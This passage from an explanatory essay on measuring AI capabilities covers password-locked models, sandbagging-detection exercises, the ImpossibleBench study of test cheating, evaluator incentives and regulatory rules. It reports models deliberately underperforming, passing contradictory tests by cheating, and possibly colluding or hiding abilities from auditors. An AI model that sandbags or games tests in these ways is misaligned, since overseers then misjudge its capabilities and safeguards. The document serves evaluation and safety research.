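An organiser can also combine results task by task. In the earlier example, evaluator A's set-up solved 60 of 100 tasks, B's solved 50 and both solved the same 40, so the pooled total was 70. This makes 70 percent a lower bound on C if the permitted elicitation includes running both set-ups, using both budgets and counting a task as solved when either succeeds. If it includes only one set-up for the whole test, the best valid score is still 60 percent.

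The overlap also gives a hint of how many solvable tasks both set-ups missed. Biologists use this reasoning, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. Here, A solved 40 of the 50 tasks that B solved, or 80 percent. If A also solves 80 percent of all the solvable tasks, its 60 successes imply a total of

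60 × 50 / 40 = 75

So the model could solve about five tasks that neither evaluator got it to solve. The standard error from chance alone is about three tasks.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a related method that uses how often rare items appear in a sample to estimate how many never appear. Researchers used it on Shakespeare's works and concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies the idea to the theorems that language models know.

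The figure of 75 assumes that a success by B doesn't make a success by A more likely. In practice, the tasks that one set-up finds easy are often easy for the other as well. The following tasks would produce exactly the same results for A and B:

| Tasks | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B | Solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hard but solvable | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
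| Total | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The model can solve 90 tasks, but the estimate is still 75 because the easy tasks increase the overlap. Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. If 15 further tasks require internet access and neither evaluator provides it, those tasks do not affect the overlap.

False successes usually make the estimate too high. Suppose five of the tasks that only A solved and five of those that only B solved are grading errors. A then has 55 genuine successes and B has 45, with 40 in common, which gives a pooled total of 60 and an estimate of about 62. The ten grading errors added 10 tasks to the pooled total and about 13 to the estimate. The pooled total also includes lucky guesses.

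On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in OpenAI's web app and six with Epoch AI's own scaffold. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, so they had four in common, which gives a capture-recapture estimate of nine solvable problems. This estimate is rough because there were so few successes.

Additional effort can find fewer and fewer new successes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the best single run solved 29 percent of the benchmark's 290 easier problems. GPT-5 solved 46 percent at least once in 32 runs, and all stored runs of all models together solved 57 percent, or 165 problems. The 32 GPT-5 runs contributed only one problem that no other group of runs had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, contributed 14. A new tool was apparently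 much better than repeating the same set-up at finding successes that other runs had missed.

Epoch AI estimated that all these models together would solve less than 70 percent of the problems, however many times they were run. Allowing for errors in at most 10 percent of the problems, it concluded that about 20 percent were probably beyond the models. It has since estimated that 43 percent of the problems contain errors. That leaves 57 percent without errors, the same share that the pooled runs had solved. The match may be partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes get credit on a flawed problem. But errors in the problems probably explain much of what had looked like a limit of the models.

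Pooling results from different models doesn't measure the capability of any one of them. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise problems in professional work without prompting, 16 models together solved 116 tasks. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, solved about half of these, and each of the other seven leading models solved at least two tasks that Opus did not.

### A dated record or a fixed protocol

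An organiser who wants to track C can publish the best valid score so far as a record, with its date, set-up, checks and corrected lower limit. In the example, the record would be 68 percent, with a lower limit of 57 percent. Physicists treat the lower limit on the proton's lifetime in much the same way. A better scaffold can later raise the record, and a reviewer who finds leaked answers can lower it.

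The record rises over time, so an organiser who judges evaluators against it needs to consider the date. A score of 66 percent reported in March may be 2 points below the record at the time and 14 points below it by September. The organiser should use the March record to judge the quality of the evaluator's work, but a reader who wants to know how much the old result understates the model's ability needs the latest one. A valid score above the record isn't a mistake, since it becomes the new record.

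The record may also be too uncertain for z-scores. Thompson and colleagues advise organisers to issue z-scores without a warning only if the squared uncertainty of the assigned value is at most a tenth of σₚ². Organisers should also set an upper limit, no higher than half of σₚ², beyond which they issue none. For a score of 68 percent on 100 tasks and a σₚ of 5 points, the ratio is 0.87, which is above both thresholds. Reducing it to a tenth would take about 870 tasks.

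Chemists have an alternative for quantities that depend on the method, such as the amount of fat that a particular solvent extracts from food. Thompson and colleagues recommend that the organiser base the assigned value on one clearly defined procedure and tell participants in advance which one. A scheme can assign different values for different methods if there is a clear need. An AI organiser could likewise fix the prompts, scaffold and budget, run the test many times and use the average as the assigned value. If that average were 46 percent, evaluators A to D would pass, and E's 68 percent would not count because it came from a different procedure. The assigned value would stay the same until the organiser changed the protocol.

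A fixed protocol therefore works well for checking whether evaluators can run a test correctly, but its result may be far below C. The dated record comes closer to C, although it can't show how much the best evaluator still missed. To measure that, an organiser needs a model built to have a known capability.

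## Testing the competence of an evaluator

When a proficiency test uses the participants' consensus as its assigned value, a laboratory counts as competent if its results are close to everyone else's. That is a poor definition of competence for AI evaluators, who may agree only because they all ran the same default scaffold.

To find the most a model can do, an evaluator has to be able to bring out capabilities the model has and avoid reporting ones it lacks. Weakness in the first skill causes an elicitation shortfall, and weakness in the second causes inflation. An organiser has to test both skills, because an evaluator could pass a test of the first alone by accepting every answer as correct, or a test of the second alone by rejecting every answer.

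Either test requires a case where the organiser already knows the right answer. Chemists can use certified reference materials, and Thompson and colleagues advise laboratories to validate their methods on suitable ones where they exist. AI researchers have had to build their own equivalent.

### Recovering a hidden capability

The usual way is to take a model that can do a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser can measure the hidden capability by supplying the password. The evaluator, who doesn't have it, must bring out the capability by other means. Recovery is the share of the hidden capability that the evaluator brings out:

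recovery = (evaluator's score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If the locked model scores 20 percent, the unlocked one 60 and the evaluator reaches 50, recovery is 30/40, or 75 percent.

Recovery is informative only if the gap between the locked and unlocked scores is large. On 100 independent tasks, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points. That error alone makes recovery uncertain by 12.5 percentage points if the gap is 40 points, and by 50 percentage points if the gap is 10.

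*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with code. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks that called for long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.

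The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, recovery stayed incomplete however many the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens what anyone can conclude from such a test. An evaluator may have no good demonstrations if the model is better at the task than any available expert.

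In that case, an evaluator that can still recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers. This training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

One demonstration is very little to learn from, so fine-tuning on it probably reveals what a model could already do instead of teaching it the task. The weak model that the locked models imitated had also been trained on good answers and remained weak, although it was much smaller than they were.

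*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) later compared more methods: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in these tests, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for programming.

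Le and colleagues dispute the verdict on steering. Their version measures how an internal signal differs between when a model answers honestly and when it underperforms, then sets the signal to its honest value. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap in eleven locked models. On three models released by Hofstätter's team, it recovered 99, 94 and 44 percent. They also ran two controls, to test whether a random change of the same size recovers nothing and whether the real change leaves a model already answering honestly unharmed.

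*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports a related experiment by the same three researchers. A change at a single layer of the model restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent. The change failed completely on a fourth type of lock. Another technique worked on that type, but it relied on a stored record of the model reading the password.

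These figures are better evidence about the methods than about how an evaluator would do with an unfamiliar model. To find the honest value, both papers used examples of the same model answering honestly, usually with the password in the prompt. An outside evaluator would have to obtain such examples some other way.

### The AI Security Institute's exercise

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a team of people instead of a single method. Another team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. The team being tested, which had three or four people, had to work out which models sandbagged and on which tests. In the first phase, this team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. In the second, it had 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune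 the models on up to 16 demonstrations.

In the first phase, the evaluators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average.

The team was much better at recovering a capability than at telling whether a model had hidden it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the test in question brought one sandbagging model above its unlocked score on every test. The team ran out of time to set up training for the kind of test on which the other model sandbagged, but the researchers found after the exercise that the method would have worked there too.

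On that second model, the password raised the score by 13 points and the fine-tuning by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270 percent. The unlocked score comes from one set-up, so it may fall short of the model's full capability, and an organiser who treats the two as equal can't explain this result. The fine-tuning may have corrected an ordinary shortfall as well as removing the lock, or it may have taught the model something new. The evaluators also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, so luck could have added to the gain.

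One of the harmless models gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the team continued to believe that it was sandbagging. This was a mistake because the team was trying to catch sandbaggers, but someone trying to measure capability might count the gain as a success, since a model that hides nothing can still score below its capability when elicitation is weak.

The gains on noughts and crosses deserve less credit. After one demonstration, most models won nearly every game, because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves it had seen. An evaluator that reported these wins as skill at the game would overstate the models' ability.

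With one team and so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such evaluators succeed.

### Locks and ordinary shortfalls

An ordinary shortfall usually has a dull cause, such as a missing tool, a small token budget, a clumsy prompt or a faulty connection. A lock hides a complete, well-practised skill behind one condition, which may make it easier to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues list three differences:

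- The lock may follow a simple rule, whereas a natural failure can depend on the context in complicated ways.
- A locked model still makes weak attempts at the task, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. A natural failure may offer nothing.
- The researchers had usually trained the model to do the task well before locking it, so the hidden skill may be closer to the surface than a natural one would be.

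They also tried locking small models from the start of training instead of afterwards. Those models took two to four times as much data to unlock, although the amounts were still small. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that start sandbagging on their own.

Testing on a locked model can also make a good evaluator look weak. Someone who builds excellent scaffolds but has no access to fine-tuning might recover little from a locked model and still find far more capability than others do in an ordinary one. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models provide no evidence about gains from tools.

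An organiser could therefore add tests that look more like everyday failures. One test could give evaluators a set-up with a planted fault, such as an output limit that cuts off long answers, and measure how much of the lost score they restore. Another could reuse an old case, such as GPT-4 Turbo's large gain from a new scaffold on CyberSecEval 2. Evaluators who had not read how the first team achieved that gain could start from the original set-up and try to match it.

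### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Testing the second skill calls for a negative control, a case that should produce no positive result. Chemists run blanks, which are samples that contain none of the substance they are testing for. For AI agents, an organiser can use tasks that no one can complete honestly.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks by changing the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 2, for example, the altered test requires 3. They told the model to follow the instructions when the two conflict, so passing an altered test means the model disobeyed. For the larger tasks, they ran the original correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and discarded any test that either could pass. Without that check, an organiser might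 penalise an evaluator for accepting an honest solution.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one impossible version of SWE-bench and 54 percent in another, but only 2.9 percent in one version of a set of shorter programming puzzles. Since an impossible task can be passed only by cheating, these figures measure how often the model cheats. To test an evaluator, an organiser would mix unlabelled impossible and ordinary tasks and ask the evaluator to list the valid successes. The share of impossible tasks on that list is the evaluator's rate of false credit. The ordinary tasks keep the evaluator from doing well by rejecting everything.

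An evaluator can keep this rate low by catching cheating afterwards. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review the runs, and the reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. If a model passes 54 of 100 impossible tasks and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the cheating, the evaluator would still credit the model with about 22 of those tasks.

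Prevention can work better. On one set of impossible puzzles, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report faulty tests. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the ordinary puzzles, so it did not weaken elicitation.

Hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks but also lowered scores on the ordinary versions. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored those scores and still stopped some of the cheating. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average score on the ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the pass rate on one impossible version from 33 to 38 percent. An organiser that looked only at the ordinary scores would count the extra attempts as better elicitation.

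Impossible tasks test for only one kind of inflation. An evaluator could reject all of them and still give credit for answers that a model memorised in training. To check for teaching or leaks during elicitation, an organiser can include a model that lacks the capability altogether. If an evaluator's method raises that model's score as much as a locked model's, the method is probably supplying the answers.

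### Equal budgets and equal access

A high recovery may reflect skill, or it may reflect money and access. In this invented example, two evaluators work on the same locked model:

| Evaluator | Access | Person-hours | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | prompts and fine-tuning | 400 | 90 |
| A | prompts only | 40 | 50 |
| B | prompts only | 40 | 65 |

A has the best result, so it is the right choice for anyone who only wants the most accurate score. But B did better when both had the same time and access, so it may be the better choice for a new contract with a fixed budget. To distinguish these two kinds of success, an organiser has to fix the hours, tokens, number of demonstrations and level of access, or publish them beside each result.

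An organiser can also set a simple baseline by spending the evaluator's whole token budget on repeated runs of a default scaffold. If that recovers 60 percent and the evaluator recovers 65 percent, the evaluator's judgement added only 5 points. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used this kind of control for a method that switches off a small share of a model's internal components. They compared their selected components with random sets of the same size. In all 16 combinations of model and selection method, the selected components recovered more than the average of every random control.

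The sandbagging exercise suggests that access can matter more than time. The evaluators did slightly better in the second phase, when they had half the hours but could train the models. This is weak evidence, since they had already spent 160 hours on the same models and the improvement was a single model. AISI's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, notes that outside evaluators often lack the access that the more promising methods require. It adds that training on demonstrations may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to show what a perfect answer looks like. A poor recovery by an outside group may therefore reflect the access its contract with the developer allows more than the skill of its staff.

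### The elicitation checklist and minimum informative budgets

An organiser can also examine how an evaluator works. The AI Security Institute uses a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material from leaking into development. They look for glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help. They report failures as well as successes in a common format, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The record also lets outsiders see whether a score was the best of two set-ups or of twenty.

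The institute says that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power, so a careless experiment can miss a great deal. It expects the norms in the more intuitive parts of the checklist to change. A completed checklist shows that an evaluator took sensible steps, but two evaluators could both tick every item and one could recover 40 percent of a hidden capability while the other recovers 90 percent. The checklist is more useful for working out afterwards why one of them did worse.

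AISI is also working on a standard for token budgets, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". It would set them by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as the budget grows. A low score at or above that budget would suggest that the model is weak, while a low score below it might only mean that the evaluator stopped too soon. Because large runs are expensive, AISI is also trying to predict their results from cheaper ones.

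A score can stop rising because of the protocol. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, which AISI attributes to weak feedback in such tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues got higher scores by dividing the same number of tokens among ten runs, so the plateau was partly due to how the tokens were used. Evaluators who set a minimum informative budget therefore have to specify the scaffold and how the tokens are divided, and they will need to revise the budget when new models use tokens differently.

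An organiser can use a locked model to check a proposed budget directly. If the curve levels off near the locked score, the protocol caused the plateau, because the model can do more. If it levels off near the unlocked score, the budget and protocol are adequate, at least for that model.

### What evaluators stand to gain

An evaluator that shows competence in an exercise may not use it in a real test. A developer wants high scores on programming and mathematics because they sell the product. It may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, since high ones can trigger expensive safeguards or delay a release. It can pursue both without saying anything false, by building a careful scaffold for the programming and mathematics tests and running the dangerous-capability tests with default settings. Its staff might recover 95 percent of a hidden capability in an exercise and never try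 those methods on a weapons test.

A developer may put less effort into eliciting a model's dangerous capabilities than its useful ones. Readers can check for this by comparing the effort behind the two kinds of score. If a developer allows 10 million tokens for each programming task and 1 million for each hacking task of similar length, the hacking score probably falls further below what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a company might hide a model's capabilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions.

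Other evaluators also have interests. An independent group may depend on a developer for early access, or build its reputation on finding dangers that others missed. A government institute that tests another country's models might want a low general score, which would suggest that its own industry is ahead, or a high score for dangerous abilities, which would support restrictions. These interests don't prove that a particular result is wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether the institute tested domestic and foreign models with equally good scaffolds and the same budgets, and whether outsiders can read the transcripts.

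Thompson and colleagues warn that laboratories use their proficiency test scores to impress customers and accreditation assessors, which pushes analysts to excel in the test instead of checking their routine work. Organisers can rarely detect or stop this. Extra effort is legitimate in AI evaluation, because finding a model's maximum performance requires it. But a recovery of 90 percent after a month of work by the best staff is weak evidence of the quality of an evaluation that two junior colleagues finish in a week.

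Some chemistry schemes occasionally send a sample through an ordinary customer, so that the laboratory doesn't know it is a test. Someone organising a test of AI evaluators could try the same with a locked model. But the studies described here locked openly available models, and an evaluator that normally tests unreleased models would notice the difference. Only a developer could lock its newest model, and the developer would then know the answer to a test of its own evaluators.

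Laboratories also include a control material in every routine run. An evaluator could similarly add a locked model and a few impossible tasks to each real evaluation, with the same staff, budget and deadline.

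## Using differing results in decisions about risk

People who decide whether to release a model often have to act before anyone has worked out why evaluators' scores differ. Two asymmetries affect the decision, and they are easy to confuse, though either can hold without the other. First, scores tend to underestimate capability when it means the most that a model can do. Second, missing a dangerous capability may do more harm than a false alarm.

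### Evidence and cost

Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Let M be the cost of leaving out safeguards that it needs, and F the cost of adding safeguards that it doesn't need. Adding them has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If M and F are equal, safeguards are worthwhile once p is above 50 percent. The limit falls to 20 percent if M is four times F, and to 5 percent if M is 19 times F. Test results change p but don't affect the limit, which depends on M and F.

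Suppose that p is 50 percent before a test. A balanced test gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, whether or not the model has the capability. A test that errs low misses the capability 80 percent of the time when the model has it, but wrongly reports it only 1 percent of the time when the model doesn't. If each test finds nothing, the decisions are as follows:

| Test | p after finding nothing | Equal costs | A miss costs 4 times as much | A miss costs 19 times as much |
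|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | no safeguards | no safeguards | safeguards |
| Errs low | 45% | no safeguards | safeguards | safeguards |

In the top row, only the costs can be asymmetric, while in the bottom row the evidence is asymmetric even if the costs are equal. A company that wants to know whether a model can convert its old software may have asymmetric evidence and equal costs, if a wasted trial would cost it as much as a missed opportunity.

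Keeping the measured result separate from the safety margin prevents people from adding a margin twice. If an evaluator measures 60 percent but reports 70 to be safe, and a regulator then lowers the danger threshold for the same reason, nobody can tell how cautious the decision was.

OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons for strengthening safeguards: preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cyber attacks, and a security incident involving Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. A pause like that is expensive, so F is not zero even when M is much larger.

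### Scores above and below a threshold

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model can do half of a set of hacking tasks, and the five evaluators in the earlier example report scores of 41, 44, 46, 47 and 68 percent. If the successes behind the 68 percent are valid, the lower limit after correcting for chance is about 57 percent, so the model has reached the threshold regardless of the other four scores. Those four scores alone wouldn't have shown that the model was below the threshold.

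If the threshold were 60 percent, the highest score would be above it but its lower limit would not. The result would be a serious warning and a reason to do more runs.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that demonstrated abilities set only a minimum for security measures. Nobody knows how far beyond that minimum the measures need to go. Some developers therefore watch for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous abilities may follow before the next scheduled test, or appear at the same time as the precursors. Better elicitation could cause this by raising the scores for both at once.

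OpenAI has described its own results as both lower and upper bounds. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's 2025 framework as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. But in its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Reasoning effort is only one setting, and a different scaffold or a larger token budget may still raise the score. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations cites a British government cyber test where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

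### Three rules for conflicting reports

A decision-maker with several reports could treat the threshold as reached if any evaluator reports a valid positive, if a majority do, or if a weighted judgement of all the evidence supports that conclusion.

To compare the first two rules, suppose that each evaluator detects a dangerous capability 40 percent of the time when the model has it, and reports it 5 percent of the time when the model doesn't. If their errors are independent, the rules perform as follows:

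| Evaluators | Any positive: detection (%) | Any positive: false alarm (%) | Majority: detection (%) | Majority: false alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 92 | 23 | 32 | 0.1 |
| 15 | over 99.9 | 54 | 21 | under 0.01 |

Adding evaluators makes the majority rule worse at detecting the capability, because most evaluators miss it. The any-positive rule almost always detects it, but with 15 evaluators it also gives false alarms for more than half of the harmless models.

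If reviewers check the positive results, catch 80 percent of the false ones and reject no genuine ones, each evaluator's false alarm rate falls from 5 to 1 percent. The combined rate for 15 evaluators is then 14 percent. Shared methods also change these figures. Fifteen evaluators who run the same default scaffold may detect little more than one would, and if they share a faulty grader, they may all raise the same false alarm.

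A weighted judgement takes account of how well each evaluator elicits. Suppose p again starts at 50 percent and four evaluators find nothing, where each would detect the capability only 20 percent of the time and report it falsely 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, p falls to 30 percent. A single negative result from an evaluator that detects the capability 90 percent of the time would instead lower p from 50 to 9 percent. If a fifth weak evaluator then joins the first four and reports a positive, p rises from 30 to about 90 percent. But if the fifth evaluator's false positive rate is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, p rises only to 46 percent.

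This rule's weakness is that someone has to choose the weights, and a developer can find a reason to discount an unwelcome result. But sometimes no single result is reliable enough to decide on alone. METR did not trust any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it weighed other evidence to judge that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

The rules can also work in sequence. Any credible positive can trigger temporary, reversible safeguards and a review of the transcripts. If the review confirms the result, the model has reached the threshold, no matter how many other evaluators missed it. If the review is inconclusive, the decision-maker has to weigh the evidence.

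### METR's case for an upper limit

A decision that a model is safe because it lacks an ability needs an upper limit. In March 2024 METR published example guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all that work first. The evaluator gives the model basic fine-tuning and the best available tools, improves the set-up on development tasks, and then runs separate test tasks. The treatment of each remaining failure depends on its cause:

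- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals, crashes and cut-off instructions. The evaluator repairs them and runs the task again, or simply counts the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development tasks but leaves them as failures in the test.
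- Tradeoffs have a fix that may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step, for instance, may run out of tokens. The evaluator may treat these as spurious, or try to fix them during development and accept those that remain.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 test tasks and 15 of its failures are spurious. Counting those 15 as successes gives 75 percent. This is not a valid score, since some of those runs might have failed anyway, but a deliberately high estimate is useful for setting an upper limit.

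The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their safety margin covers later gains from elicitation, scale and time. METR suggests testing these declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score. To guard against a developer that wants a low result, METR also treats it as evidence of gaming if excluding or repeating runs lowers the score significantly.

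The argument holds only if evaluators can tell the kinds of failure apart and the margin is large enough. METR had not tried the whole procedure or confirmed that the categories behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

In late 2025 METR argued for an upper limit on the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's 50 percent time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then checked several ways this estimate could be too low. Counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. The model had up to 32 million tokens per attempt but gained little beyond 5 million. Two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, seemed to do worse than METR's.

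METR then projected the trend forward and took a value near the top of the range of outcomes, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that this was still too low for the two dangers it was considering: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and AI systems maintaining themselves independently of humans.

This argument assumes that the trend will continue, and METR said it could not rule out a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. The argument also relied on OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not verified, that the company had not suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any elicitation method known to improve performance drastically. METR's standard estimate for Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, below the projected limit, but the confidence interval reached 40 hours, so the projection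 remains unconfirmed.

### Redwood's conditions

A narrower limit, on what a model will do in one particular deployment, may be easier to defend. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) distinguishes between setting a limit on what human attackers could get from the model and setting one on what the model might do by itself if real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

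For human attackers, Redwood requires, much as Barnett and Thiergart do, that the testers be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The conclusion holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. The developer can respond to a worse result only if the model is still secure on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to anticipate the work of the whole research community.

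Limiting what the model might do by itself takes more assumptions. If evaluators prompt a version trained to help with any request, they have to list the ways in which it might underperform, show that the training removes most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. If they fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, they need three things to be true:

- A model that would underperform in the test also does so during the fine-tuning.
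- The training signal penalises underperformance.
- The training actually removes it.

Training on some dangerous tasks and training on human demonstrations can each fail to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on the other five. If a model hides only its ability to collude with other models, and the collusion task is in the test half, the training won't correct this. Training on human demonstrations can also hold a model back if its best strategy differs from the ones humans use. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents worked differently from the human participants, checking their score about eight times as often.

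Password-locked models can test some of these assumptions, but Redwood notes that developers can lock only abilities they have already observed. These tests therefore can't cover an ability that nobody knows how to elicit.

OpenAI estimated the worst case for its open model gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might. Because this took so many resources, OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Such a review can find gaps in the argument, but it doesn't produce a second score to compare with the developer's.

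### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for them to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of eliciting too little. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could achieve and the tools and scaffolds that the developer expects people to use with the model.

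The chapter also recommends giving evaluation teams enough computing power for long and repeated runs, engineers to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Developers must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators as well. They may go without if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. They may also go without if an early search finds nobody suitable, but then they must allow for the extra uncertainty. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, among other things.

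The provisions on elicitation, risk acceptance and external evaluation don't specify which score prevails if the outside evaluator's is higher. The developer must give the regulator any available external reports, subject to confidentiality, and explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision. It must also update its report if a later result suggests that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A higher external score could therefore force a new assessment, but it doesn't automatically decide the outcome.

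Company policies add some outside scrutiny. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on external review, which covers how reviewers are chosen, when they do their work, what they have access to, and what the review contains. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request reviews of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These provisions let outsiders challenge the company's reasoning, although they can review a report without retesting the model. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework in August, according to eWeek.

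### Buying and comparing models

Someone choosing a model for everyday work usually cares more about typical performance at a realistic cost than about maximum performance. Suppose model A completes 90 percent of a company's tasks at $4 each, and model B completes 85 percent at $0.50 each. If each failure takes $10 worth of an employee's time, the average cost per task is $5 with A and $2 with B. A is cheaper only if a failure costs more than $70.

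OpenAI advertises GPT-5.6 Sol by saying it comes within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on a broad index of capabilities, in 61 percent less time and at roughly half the estimated cost. The comparison is the seller's own and uses Sol's maximum reasoning setting, so a buyer who plans to use a cheaper setting needs a test at that setting.

A higher score from a better scaffold matters to buyers only if they can use the scaffold and its benefits justify setting it up. To compare models, they can run each one several times with the software and budget they expect to use, and average the scores. A result that is too high or too low would then mislead them, much as it would in a laboratory test. Overestimating a model may even do more harm than underestimating it, for instance if a hospital relies on it to check prescriptions. The hospital would have good reason to base its decision on a cautious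 lower limit for typical performance, even if another evaluator had got a much higher score with more effort.
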